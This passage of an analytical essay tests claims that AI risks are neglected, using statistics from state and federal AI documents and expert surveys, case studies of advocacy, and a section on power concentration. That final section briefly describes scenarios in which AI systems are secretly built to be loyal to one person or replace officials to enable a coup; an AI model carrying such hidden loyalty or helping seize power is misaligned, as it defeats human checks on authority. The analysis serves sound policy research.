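Severity also needs a scale with a true zero. The Delphi survey's mean severity runs from 1 to 5, so a risk that was certain to do negligible harm would still score 1. Under the formula, it would deserve 29% as much attention as dangerous capabilities, the top-rated risk at 3.49. The scale also compresses large differences, since each step up the financial column multiplies the loss by at least 100. The hypothetical risk that MIT FutureTech uses to explain the calculation has a mean severity of 2.55 and a 5% chance of catastrophe.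 Dangerous capabilities deserve about 1.4 times as much attention as that risk based on mean severity, but 4.3 times as much based on the chance of catastrophe, which is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The chance of catastrophe is closer to what the formula requires, because the worst outcomes make up most of the expected harm.

### Eighteen state reports against the literature

Many American states have set up committees to study AI and advise on policy. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the risks in these committees' reports with those in the research literature. They ran up to 64 Google searches for each state, found committees in 31, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published one. The reports ranged from 5 to 100 pages.

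They counted a risk only if a report presented it as a risk, a challenge or a concern. A statement that personal data might leak counted, but "Data privacy is important" did not. One researcher then matched each mention to the 24 MIT categories, consulting the others when necessary. They did not weight mentions by detail or emphasis, so one sentence counted as much as a chapter. For the literature, they used the March 2025 version of the MIT repository, which drew on 65 documents, and took the share of those documents that mention each risk.

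The table shows six of the 24 risks. Its last two columns give the probability of a result that differs from the literature by at least this much, in the same direction, if the committees had the same priorities as the literature.

| Risk | Literature | State reports | Probability | Probability, adjusted for shorter lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% (none) | 0.000008 | 0.0005 |
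| Weapons and cyberattacks | 57% | 16% (3) | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% (1) | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Power concentration | 41% | 16% (3) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Multi-agent risk | 3% | 0% (none) | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% (9) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Two of these risks, AI systems that pursue their own goals and multi-agent risk, appear in none of the 18 reports, but only the first absence would be surprising if the committees behaved like the literature. Suppose that each report had the same chance of mentioning a risk as a source in the literature does, and treat the literature's share as exact. Each report would then have a 52% chance of leaving out AI systems that pursue their own goals, and the probability that all 18 would do so is 0.52<sup>18</sup>, or about 0.000008. For multi-agent risk, the probability is 0.97<sup>18</sup>, or about 0.58.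 We would expect about nine reports to mention the first risk and fewer than one to mention the second.

The lack of any mention of multi-agent risk is therefore no evidence that state committees treat it differently from researchers. Studying more states wouldn't help much. Even without correcting for the number of risks tested, it would take 99 reports with no mention to bring the probability below 5%, and there are only 50 states.

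For a count above zero, the calculation adds up the probabilities of every result that low or lower. If *p* is the literature's share and *k* the number of reports that mention the risk, the probability is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ<sub>j=0…k</sub> C(18, *j*) *p<sup>j</sup>* (1 − *p*)<sup>18−j</sup>

where C(18, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reports from 18. For power concentration, with *p* = 0.41 and *k* = 3, this comes to about 0.03. Taken alone, that would pass the usual 5% threshold.

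### Correcting for 24 risks and shorter lists

But the comparison covers 24 risks, so chance alone would produce an average of up to 0.65 results as extreme as the one for power concentration. Finding one is therefore unremarkable. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.2%. The results for AI pursuing its own goals, weapons and cyberattacks, and unequal performance meet this threshold, but those for power concentration and loss of human agency do not. Unequal performance meets it only narrowly and would fail if the threshold were halved to allow for unexpected results in either direction.

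Migineishvili and colleagues used a more lenient test. They first found a significant difference between the two sets of risks as a whole (χ² = 40.04, *p* = 0.015). To identify the risks responsible, they looked for standardised residuals, which measure how far a count is from its expected value, of at least 1.28 in either direction. They describe this as 90% confidence, which is right for differences in one direction, but for both directions it is about 80%. At that level, roughly five of the 24 risks would pass by chance, and five is the number that passed. The overall difference is probably real, but the list of risks behind it is less certain than it appears in their table.

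A second correction, for the length of the lists, matters even more. The percentages for all 24 risks imply that the average report mentions about six of them, while the average source in the literature mentions 8.5. A committee with the same priorities as the literature but a shorter list would therefore mention each risk about 0.71 times as often. The last column of the table gives the results after multiplying the literature's shares by this figure.

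Only two results then pass the corrected threshold. Compared with the literature, the reports cover AI systems pursuing their own goals less, and systems that work less well for some groups much more. The shortage for weapons and cyberattacks no longer passes, and the one for power concentration could easily be chance. This doesn't show that the committees gave power concentration enough attention, because with 18 reports, even a fairly large shortage would often go undetected.

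The shares from the literature are inexact, but this makes little difference to the most striking result. If the true share for AI pursuing its own goals were 36% instead of 48%, the probability that all 18 reports would omit it would still be only about 0.0003, before adjusting for shorter lists. Treating the reports as independent is a more serious problem. If committees read one another's work or heard from the same experts, the 18 reports are weaker evidence than this probability suggests.

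The figure for weapons and cyberattacks needs care for another reason, which is that the study gives it as 13% in the text and 16% in the table. Two reports out of 18 would be 11% and three would be 17%, so 13% is impossible. The table's figure is presumably three reports, rounded down.

### Why a gap between two agendas is not yet neglect

The two collections had different purposes, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The MIT repository includes only sources that classify AI risks, but eleven of the 18 committees wanted to promote economic growth, and ten wanted to improve government services with AI. The committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks. The researchers scored depth from zero to two for each report and sector. For government services, benefits got 30 of a possible 36 points and risks got 21. A committee asked how its state should buy software may have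 had good reason not to discuss systems that resist human control.

The choice of witnesses may also have mattered. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, 19 from industry and only three from civic groups. The study doesn't test whether committees with more industry witnesses mention different risks, and 18 reports would probably be too few to tell.

The comparison's main weakness is that a risk's share of the literature is also a measure of attention, not severity. The comparison can show which risks researchers cover and state committees don't, or the reverse, but if both ignore a risk, the gap will be close to zero. For example, multi-agent risk and AI welfare each appear in 3% of the literature and none of the reports. By this standard, both get nearly the right amount of attention, even if they deserve much more.

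### Federal documents against expert ratings

Expert ratings are a better measure of severity, because an expert can rate a risk as severe even if few people have written about it. The table below compares three results from the Delphi survey with the number of US federal documents that mention each risk, out of the 684 that Hung and colleagues studied.

| Risk | Federal documents | Chance of catastrophe | Experts who chose it as a top concern | Fall in chance of catastrophe with precautions |
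|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 21.5% | 21.6% | 10 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 16.6% | At most 21.6% | 10 points |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 17% | At most 21.6% | 8 points |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 17% | At most 21.6% | 5 points |
| Power concentration | 21 | 18.0% | 23.5% | 7 points |

The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, and the other survey results come from Saeri and colleagues. Three of the risks were not among the five that experts chose most often, so the share for each is at most 21.6%, the lowest share among those five.

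Each risk's share of attention among these five depends heavily on which risks are included. With all five, AI pursuing its own goals gets 0.43 of its deserved share. Competitive dynamics has by far the most mentions, but talk of competing with China may have inflated its count. Leaving out competitive dynamics raises the ratio for AI pursuing its own goals to 0.75.

Dividing each risk's mentions by its yardstick score avoids this problem. The result does not depend on the other risks in the set, and it ranks the risks as the ratio *r* would.

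| Risk | Mentions per point of catastrophe risk | Mentions per point of top concern | Mentions per point of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 15.1 | At least 11.6 | 25.1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 5.7 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 2.2 | At least 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Environmental harm | 2.2 | At least 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Power concentration | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Power concentration comes last in every column. Relative to its chance of causing a catastrophe, it gets about a fifth as many mentions as dangerous capabilities and about half as many as environmental harm.

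Power concentration gets fewer mentions than environmental harm, although its estimated chance of catastrophe is higher and falls more with precautions. It is therefore the more neglected of the two under any rule that gives more attention to riskier and more tractable problems, even without assuming logarithmic returns. Checking for this kind of dominance is useful because it makes much of the argument about formulas unnecessary.

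### The fall between scenarios as a sign of tractability

The last column uses the difference between the survey's two scenarios. If tractability is the fraction of a risk that practical precautions would remove, then severity multiplied by tractability equals the fall in percentage points. For power concentration, precautions would remove seven of the 18 points.

This is a rough measure. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the larger falls. Experts may think precautions work better against those risks, they may know that work on them has already begun, or the risks may have had further to fall because they started higher. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons, and it left out what the precautions would cost.

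Still, including it is better than ignoring tractability, and it answers the objection that governments may say little about power concentration because they can do little about it. The panel expected practical precautions to reduce power concentration by more than they would reduce environmental harm, which nearly twice as many federal documents mention. One panellist, however, called power concentration "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

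### Which results survive

Power concentration ranks last among the five risks on all three measures, and this ranking is fairly resistant to errors in the survey. If the chance of catastrophe were 12.1%, the bottom of its 95% interval, power concentration would still get only 1.7 mentions per point, compared with 2.2 for the next lowest risk. In the last column, power concentration would overtake AI pursuing its own goals only if the true fall were below about 4.4 points, rather than seven.

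The document count is less reliable. If 40 documents mentioned power concentration instead of 21, it would match environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals in the first column. The language model would have had to miss 19 of the 40, which is unlikely but possible for a risk that people describe in many different ways. Power concentration also has the fewest documents with detailed measures of the three, with one, compared with two for environmental harm and ten for AI pursuing its own goals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found power concentration among the five least covered risks in its wider collection of about 1,000 documents, but most of those are American too, so this is not an independent check.

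The order of AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm does not hold across the three columns. They tie in the first, and the limits in the second don't settle which ranks higher. In the third, environmental harm gets more attention per point because experts expect precautions to achieve less against it. So a claim that one is more neglected than the other is really a claim about tractability.

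Multi-agent risk can be compared using a lower limit on its chance of causing a catastrophe. The panel put that chance above 5% for every risk even with precautions, so it should be higher without them. Nine federal documents mention multi-agent risk, or fewer than 1.8 per percentage point. That is less than environmental harm gets, and also less than power concentration gets if the panel's estimate for multi-agent risk without precautions is above 7.7%. This is much better evidence than the zero in the state reports, because there are more documents and the measure of severity doesn't depend on how often researchers mention the risk. But it relies on a single measure of severity, and the count is small enough that half a dozen missed documents would change the result a good deal.

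The federal pattern for power concentration doesn't hold in the state reports. Three of the 18 reports mention it, as many as mention environmental harm and more than mention dangerous capabilities (two), competitive dynamics (one) or AI pursuing its own goals (none). These counts are too small to establish a new ranking, but they don't support the idea that power concentration gets the least attention for its severity on every agenda. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that US federal documents about AI mention power concentration less than its expert ratings would justify, at least compared with the other four risks.

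AI welfare is in neither table because the Delphi survey had no suitable scale for it. Without a severity score to divide by, its gap is unknown rather than zero.

### A checklist for claims of neglect

Most claims that an AI risk is neglected come with a single striking number. These questions help readers judge how well that number supports the claim.

1. **Which agenda does the number describe?** A risk can be missing from AI bills because an older law covers it, or from public benchmarks because companies test for it privately.
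2. **Is it coverage or a share of attention?** If one collection has longer lists of risks than the other, almost every risk will look neglected in the one with shorter lists.
3. **Does the yardstick measure something other than attention?** Papers, grants and news stories can show that two groups have different priorities. They can't show that both are wrong.
4. **How many mentions would you expect if nothing were amiss?** Multiply the expected share by the number of documents. If the answer is below three, finding none is weak evidence, since that would happen more than about one time in 20 by chance.
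5. **How many risks did the author check?** With 24 risks, one result at the 5% level is about what luck would produce. It helps if the author named the risk before counting.
6. **How many coding errors would remove the gap?** A gap that depends on five documents needs a person to read those five, along with a sample of those in which the coder found nothing.
7. **Does the claim allow for tractability?** A severe risk can reasonably get little attention if nobody knows how to reduce it, although research into how to do so may still be worth paying for.
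8. **Does the order depend on a formula?** The claim is stronger if the risk has both less attention and a higher score than another risk, because no choice of formula can then reverse the two.
9. **What happens with another yardstick or another agenda?** An author who tried only one of each may have picked the most dramatic pair.
10. **Does the claim move from a gap to a culprit?** A low ratio is equally compatible with obstruction, delay and honest oversight.

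## Testing whether the lack of a constituency is the cause

US federal documents mention power concentration less than its expert ratings would justify, and the risk has few rich backers. The lack of backers may explain the lack of attention, but so may more ordinary causes. If a constituency is missing, perhaps nobody asks for action, or perhaps people want to ask but somebody or something stops them, which is a nondecision. An analyst has to rule out the ordinary causes and then find out whether anyone tried to ask for action.

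### Six ordinary explanations

| Explanation | What you would see if it were true | What you would see after a nondecision |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is new | Attention grows about as fast as it did for other risks at the same age | Attention stays flat for years while newer risks overtake it |
| Nobody knows what to do about it | Documents describe the harm but propose nothing, and attention jumps when someone finds a remedy | Workable proposals exist, but no committee schedules them |
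| The evidence is thin | Agencies ask for studies and pay for them | People who hold the data withhold it, or funders turn down qualified people who offer to do the studies |
| It goes by another name | A careful reader finds the idea where a keyword search found nothing | The idea is missing under every name |
| Another body deals with it | That body has staff, a budget and recent cases | Each body says the risk belongs to another one |
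| The work is secret | Leaks, contracts, job adverts or later papers reveal it | The files, once open, contain nothing, or contain an instruction to drop the subject |

The easiest question to settle is usually whether people already work on the risk under another name, because that only takes reading. For example, a labour inspector who investigates software that manages warehouse workers may never use the phrase "loss of human agency".

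Showing that another body deals with a risk takes more evidence than its formal remit. If a competition authority could act on concentrated control of AI but has opened no case in five years, its remit is weak evidence that anyone is handling the problem. Secrecy is the hardest explanation to rule out, since an outsider may see nothing whether or not someone is working on the risk in secret.

Thin evidence and a lack of remedies are hard to treat as separate explanations, because a missing constituency can cause both. Researchers produce the evidence and most of the remedies, and somebody has to pay them. A government might truthfully say that it can't act on a risk because nobody understands it, when the reason for that is that nobody funded the research. A useful test is whether qualified people offered to fill the gap and failed to get funding. Rejected grant proposals would show this,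 but funders seldom publish them.

### Comparing matched risks

One test of the constituency explanation is to find two risks that are alike except for their backers. They should be about equally severe, tractable and old. The analyst then compares the attention they get on an agenda that the backers don't pay for directly. (Comparing grants would be circular, since grants are what makes a constituency funded.)

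Power concentration and AI systems that pursue their own goals are a fairly close pair in the Delphi survey. Experts gave them almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe and expected practical precautions to help about equally. The largest safety foundation funds work on AI pursuing its own goals. Work on power concentration has a few smaller funders, and some of the biggest lobbying spenders oppose it. Nearly twice as many federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals as mention power concentration. So far, the evidence fits the constituency explanation.

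Foundation money explains two other comparisons less well. Environmental harm is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI pursuing its own goals and appears in as many federal documents, although its backers are mostly local campaigners and environmental charities. A few of the state reports mention power concentration, but none mentions AI pursuing its own goals. If foundation money increased attention everywhere, more state reports should mention AI pursuing its own goals than power concentration.

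A possible reason is that backers gain attention mainly where they work, and safety groups may have put more effort into Washington than into state committees. An analyst could check this by comparing states where these groups have campaigned with states where they haven't.

No pair of risks matches completely. For example, power concentration comes under competition laws that are older than AI, and nothing similar exists for AI systems that pursue their own goals. I would still trust two or three well-chosen pairs more than a statistical model of all 24 risks, because the model would have to separate the effects of severity, tractability, age, older laws and money using only 24 data points.

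### Following one risk over time

Following a single risk over time avoids the matching problem, because the risk stays roughly the same while its backing changes. The analyst records when somebody first raised the risk, when an organised, funded group took it up, and when attention rose. If attention rose before the group took up the risk, the group may have followed the attention instead of causing it.

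Attention to AI as a whole has been growing, so the analyst also needs to compare the risk with a similar one that received no new support. Suppose papers on a risk go from 10 a year to 40 after a foundation starts supporting it, while papers on the comparison risk go from 10 to 20. General growth then accounts for 10 of the 30 additional papers, and the foundation may have caused the other 20. If it also paid for all 20, its support increased attention to the risk but didn't persuade anyone else to care about it.

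The 2026 call for proposals on multi-agent safety is a chance to test this explanation. The call will almost certainly produce papers, because it funds them. Governance documents are a better measure because it doesn't fund those. Only nine federal documents mentioned the risk before the call, so a real increase should be easy to see.

### How autonomous weapons found a sponsor

Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human operator, are a well-documented case of a risk that gained backers late. The political scientist Charli Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that campaigners began raising the issue in 2004 and that the large advocacy organisations ignored them for years. When Carpenter asked leading disarmament campaigners about it in 2009, they said that war zones had more serious dangers and that nobody had built such weapons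 yet.

In late 2011 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged the ethical problems in a speech. Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012 calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Thirty organisations came to its London conference in April 2013, and a UN conference took up the subject in 2014.

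Carpenter argues that a few central organisations decide which issues the rest of the network takes seriously, a process she calls "agenda vetting". Two other issues make her explanation more convincing. Depleted uranium munitions were already in use, and critics said they harmed thousands of people. Drones with human pilots resonated much more with the public. Campaigners still chose to seek a ban on a weapon that didn't exist yet, so neither present harm nor public concern can explain the choice on its own.

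In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with people who work in this network and asked how leading organisations select issues. The answers fell into five groups: who is promoting the issue, which organisation might adopt it, the wider politics, the features of the issue, and relations within the network. When participants judged specific candidate issues, they brought up the issue's features and relations within the network much more consistently than the other three. For example, an organisation might leave an issue alone because a partner already works on it. But people don't always know why they made a choice, and may give more respectable reasons than the real ones.

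In this case a backer with little influence made almost no progress for eight years. After a backer with money and standing took up the issue, other organisations followed within weeks. That order fits the constituency explanation well, but other things had changed by 2012. Armed drones had become common, which made weapons without any operator easier to imagine. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions had also freed some campaigners for new work, though it can't explain why they passed over depleted uranium. Human Rights Watch may also have picked an issue that it expected to gain support anyway.

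The organisations that declined to take up the issue were the campaigners' natural allies, so a search only for hostile companies, such as arms manufacturers, would have missed them. Human Rights Watch eventually became the sponsor. There were no victims yet who could have taken that role, but having money and a moral reason to act was enough.

Getting governments to agree took much longer. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that UN talks in November 2026 ended with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop rules within two years. Supporters had wanted legally binding rules quickly, and Russia's opposition weakened the result. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.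 In Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat complained that military powers had imposed many obstacles.

The main advocacy groups took up the issue in about a month, but more than 13 years passed between the campaign's launch and an agreement to start developing rules. A sponsor could put the issue on the agenda but couldn't make the strongest military powers give way. By then their opposition was public, so the later delay was an ordinary political defeat rather than a nondecision.

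### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence on chatbots gained a different kind of backer, families and states that sued the companies. The MIT list of 2024 already included it under overreliance, yet Strauss and colleagues' search of high-risk topics found no papers on relationships with chatbots up to March 2025. In October 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued Character.ai, and other families later brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

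Olson's argument helps explain why families could act. A bereaved parent has lost so much that they may sue even if nobody else does, and a lawyer who works for a share of the damages can remove most of the cost of suing. Families therefore became a constituency without a foundation's backing.

The issue already had attention when the state attorneys general went to court, because families had sued and journalists had covered the cases. But a state has investigators and a budget, so it can keep an issue on the agenda after the press loses interest. The public was probably receptive, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about unstable relationships and mental health.

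The order of events doesn't prove that the families caused the later attention. Many more people were using chatbots by 2026, so the harm itself had probably grown. The lawsuits also supplied missing evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that researchers never see. Lack of evidence is one of the ordinary explanations for neglect, and a constituency can remove it by going to court.

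Cognitive dependency would be a useful comparison because it also grows as more people use chatbots but rarely produces a victim with a strong legal case. If research and laws on chatbots' role in suicide grow much faster than those on cognitive dependency, plaintiffs are a likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because a death is also more serious and newsworthy.

Coders should be careful not to record every one of these lawsuits as attention to emotional dependence, because that would make the risk look better covered than it is. The state complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence, along with claims that ChatGPT was safe for children. They hardly cover the case of a lonely adult who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and comes to no obvious harm.

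### Testing who leads whom

With regular counts from two groups, an analyst can test whether one group's attention predicts the other's. Let *y<sub>t</sub>* be the attention that legislators pay to a risk in week *t*, and *x<sub>t</sub>* the attention that a possible backer pays. A simple model with two weeks of history is

*y<sub>t</sub>* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*y*<sub>t−2</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>t−1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>t−2</sub> + error

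The *b* terms account for the effect of the legislators' own past attention, since one busy week may follow another. If the *c* terms differ from zero, the backer's past attention helps predict the legislators' attention even after accounting for that effect. The analyst then swaps *x* and *y* and runs the model again. If the backer leads, its past attention should help predict the legislators' attention, but not the other way around.

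In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) applied a three-group version of this method to American discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019. The data were 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three themes: innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition with other countries.

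Before running that model, Schiff compared the groups within the same week. The table shows how much one group's messages rose above their weekly average when the other group's rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation.

| Theme | Rise in Congress's tweets with the public's | *p* | Rise in the public's tweets with Congress's | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 22.4% | 0.003 | 2.4% | 0.002 |
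| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 | 1.7% | 0.042 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 | 2.8% | 0.161 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 | 1.4% | 0.694 |

The *p*-values are nearly the same in both directions, as one would expect if both columns measured the same association. Schiff takes the larger percentages on the left as a sign that the public influences Congress much more than the reverse. But the percentages probably differ mainly because Congress sent only a few tweets about AI a week, so its count varied widely relative to its average, while the public sent about 31,000. Comparisons within a week also can't show whether the public's attention or Congress's changed first.

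The model with past weeks is better evidence. In that model, public attention explained about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no such influence on the public. This result still depends partly on an assumption about who reacts to whom within a week. Schiff also warns that an outside event could affect both groups. If the public tweets about a new product the same day and Congress responds to it two weeks later, the public will seem to lead Congress even if neither influences the other.

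Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but had no special influence on ethics. The public's influence is a little surprising, since Barberá and colleagues found in 2019 that the general public did not lead Congress across 100 policy topics. The conclusion about ethics is less certain than it sounds, because there were so few tweets from Congress that the difference between the estimates for innovation (20.2%) and ethics (13.1%) could easily be chance.

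The trend in ethics is more informative about constituencies. Over three years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's tweets about AI to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Something other than the mass of people tweeting about AI probably moved Congress. Schiff mentions a specialised public of academics and civil-society groups that focuses on AI ethics, but its messages would not be noticeable among 4.9 million others.

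A test of the constituency explanation would therefore study particular organisations instead of the general public, using data on their grants, reports or meetings with officials. This would be difficult because a grant may take two years to produce a paper, so weekly data are no use, and ten years of quarterly data contain only 40 observations. The study is also old for this subject, because it ends three years before ChatGPT appeared.

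### When both sides say they are neglected

People who worry about discrimination, surveillance and other present harms often say that talk of extinction takes attention from those harms, while those who worry about extinction have long said that hardly anyone takes it seriously.

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, makes the first case at length. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to a calculation common among people who prioritize the far future. If AI has a 1% chance of preventing a trillion future lives, the expected loss is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this calculation, that loss outweighs any violation of rights this year. They argue that the result looks neutral but leaves out moral views that are hard to express in numbers.

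They also think extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies because the risk does not threaten today's business. Profits continue if AI stays under control, and they no longer matter if it doesn't. As evidence that this argument attracts funding, they point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) directed to AI safety research. They give emotional manipulation of users as one example of a present risk that can be neglected as a result.

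Other critics share the worry. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with them. A UK House of Lords committee said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the committee but argues that a focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe the global South's situation either. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before language models existed.

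The $336 million shows that extinction risk has rich supporters, but not that other risks lost anything, because nobody knows where the money would have gone otherwise. A donor who worries about human extinction might have spent it on pandemics rather than on biased hiring software. To establish crowding out, a critic would need to find money, staff or legislative time that was being used for one risk, or was about to be, and went to another instead.

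Extinction risk did lack a natural constituency, though. Its harm would fall on everyone, so no group has a special reason to pay for preventing it, and most of the people who would die or never be born can't vote today. Trippenbach and colleagues describe further obstacles: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. A few donors made up for this in research funding, but they haven't created a mass movement.

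Each side can be right about a different agenda. More than twice as many federal documents mention unfair discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and news articles are over four times as likely to cover legal and rights-related harms as existential ones. The largest safety foundations have the opposite priorities, so someone who looks at foundation grants will think that present harms get less attention than existential ones, while someone who reads bills or newspapers may well think they get more.

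A falling share can also look like crowding out when nothing has been crowded out. Suppose 40 of 100 AI bills deal with discrimination one year, and 60 of 200 do the next. The share has dropped from 40% to 30%, but there are 20 more bills on discrimination. The critic could still be right if there would otherwise have been 80 such bills, but showing that would take evidence that legislators changed their plans.

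### What talk of extinction does to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed between groups in subject but not in tone.

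People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

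| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction talk distracted people, the changes should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. Only the rating of impact in the second study fell, by 0.42 points, and after adjustment this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

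People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the side that worries about extinction, treats the study as proof that claims of one AI worry displacing another are usually false. The evidence roughly supports this for individual concern, and it fits the pattern of answers in the Clearer Thinking survey.

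The main questions let people raise one rating without lowering another, but institutions have limited time and money. A committee with ten hearing days has to take time from one topic to give more to another, and a foundation that has already set its budget for the year has to do the same with money. Five headlines in one survey are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

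The evidence on whether issues crowd each other out within institutions is mixed, with some signs of it in Crenson's cities but no consistent pattern in global health during the pandemic. For AI, a good test would track individual legislators and grant officers before and after a surge of interest in extinction risk, such as the one leading up to the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. If the same people then dropped bills or grants on discrimination, that would be much better evidence of crowding out than a comparison of totals.

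### Claims of neglect as appeals for money

Calling a risk neglected is also a way to ask for support. Many donors influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, explicitly favour overlooked causes. An organisation that wants their money therefore has a reason to call its cause neglected. Both sides of the extinction dispute have this incentive. AlgorithmWatch ends its paper by presenting its own work as the alternative, and groups that study extinction risk make similar appeals to their donors.

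The claims may still be true. People who work on a risk are often the first to notice that nobody else does, and they may have chosen it for that reason. But they also have little to gain from saying that it gets enough attention, as the continued complaints from advocates for tuberculosis and malaria suggest.

One way to test such a claim is to ask how much attention would be enough. An answer such as 50 full-time researchers, or binding rules in the United States and the EU, is a standard that others can dispute and later check. If the answer rises every time the field grows, the claim reflects the organisation's need for funds more than the risk.

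## Which AI risks the evidence marks as neglected

The evidence of neglect is strongest for power concentration. Multi-agent risk comes second, although its newness explains much of the lack of attention. The evidence is weaker for gradual loss of human agency and for AI welfare, because existing counts and surveys measure both badly. Environmental harm is a useful contrast because it has organised campaigners, yet US federal AI documents seldom mention it.

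### Power concentration

The term covers two different worries. One is the economic worry that a few companies could control a technology that everyone else depends on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of business use of language models through direct software connections. A fault in one of these services could therefore disrupt many companies at once. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) adds that the rising cost of computing power makes it harder for universities and small organisations to take part in the most advanced research, and that states increasingly depend on infrastructure that private companies control.

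The other worry is that a small group could use AI to seize power, or to keep it without any check. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will obey, and a dictator needs police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, described three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

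- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- Somebody secretly builds a loyalty to themselves into AI systems that other people later trust, such as those that run military equipment.
- One group has sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and acts before others catch up.

Nobody has carried out a coup in any of these ways, but AI is already making mass surveillance, a tool of authoritarian rule, cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch a population of 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, although it doesn't create authoritarian rule by itself.

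*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. This is a good objection to the economic worry, because a company with a large market share can still lose customers, lawsuits and political fights. It has less force against the coup scenarios, in which correction fails because the people who would have refused an order are no longer there.

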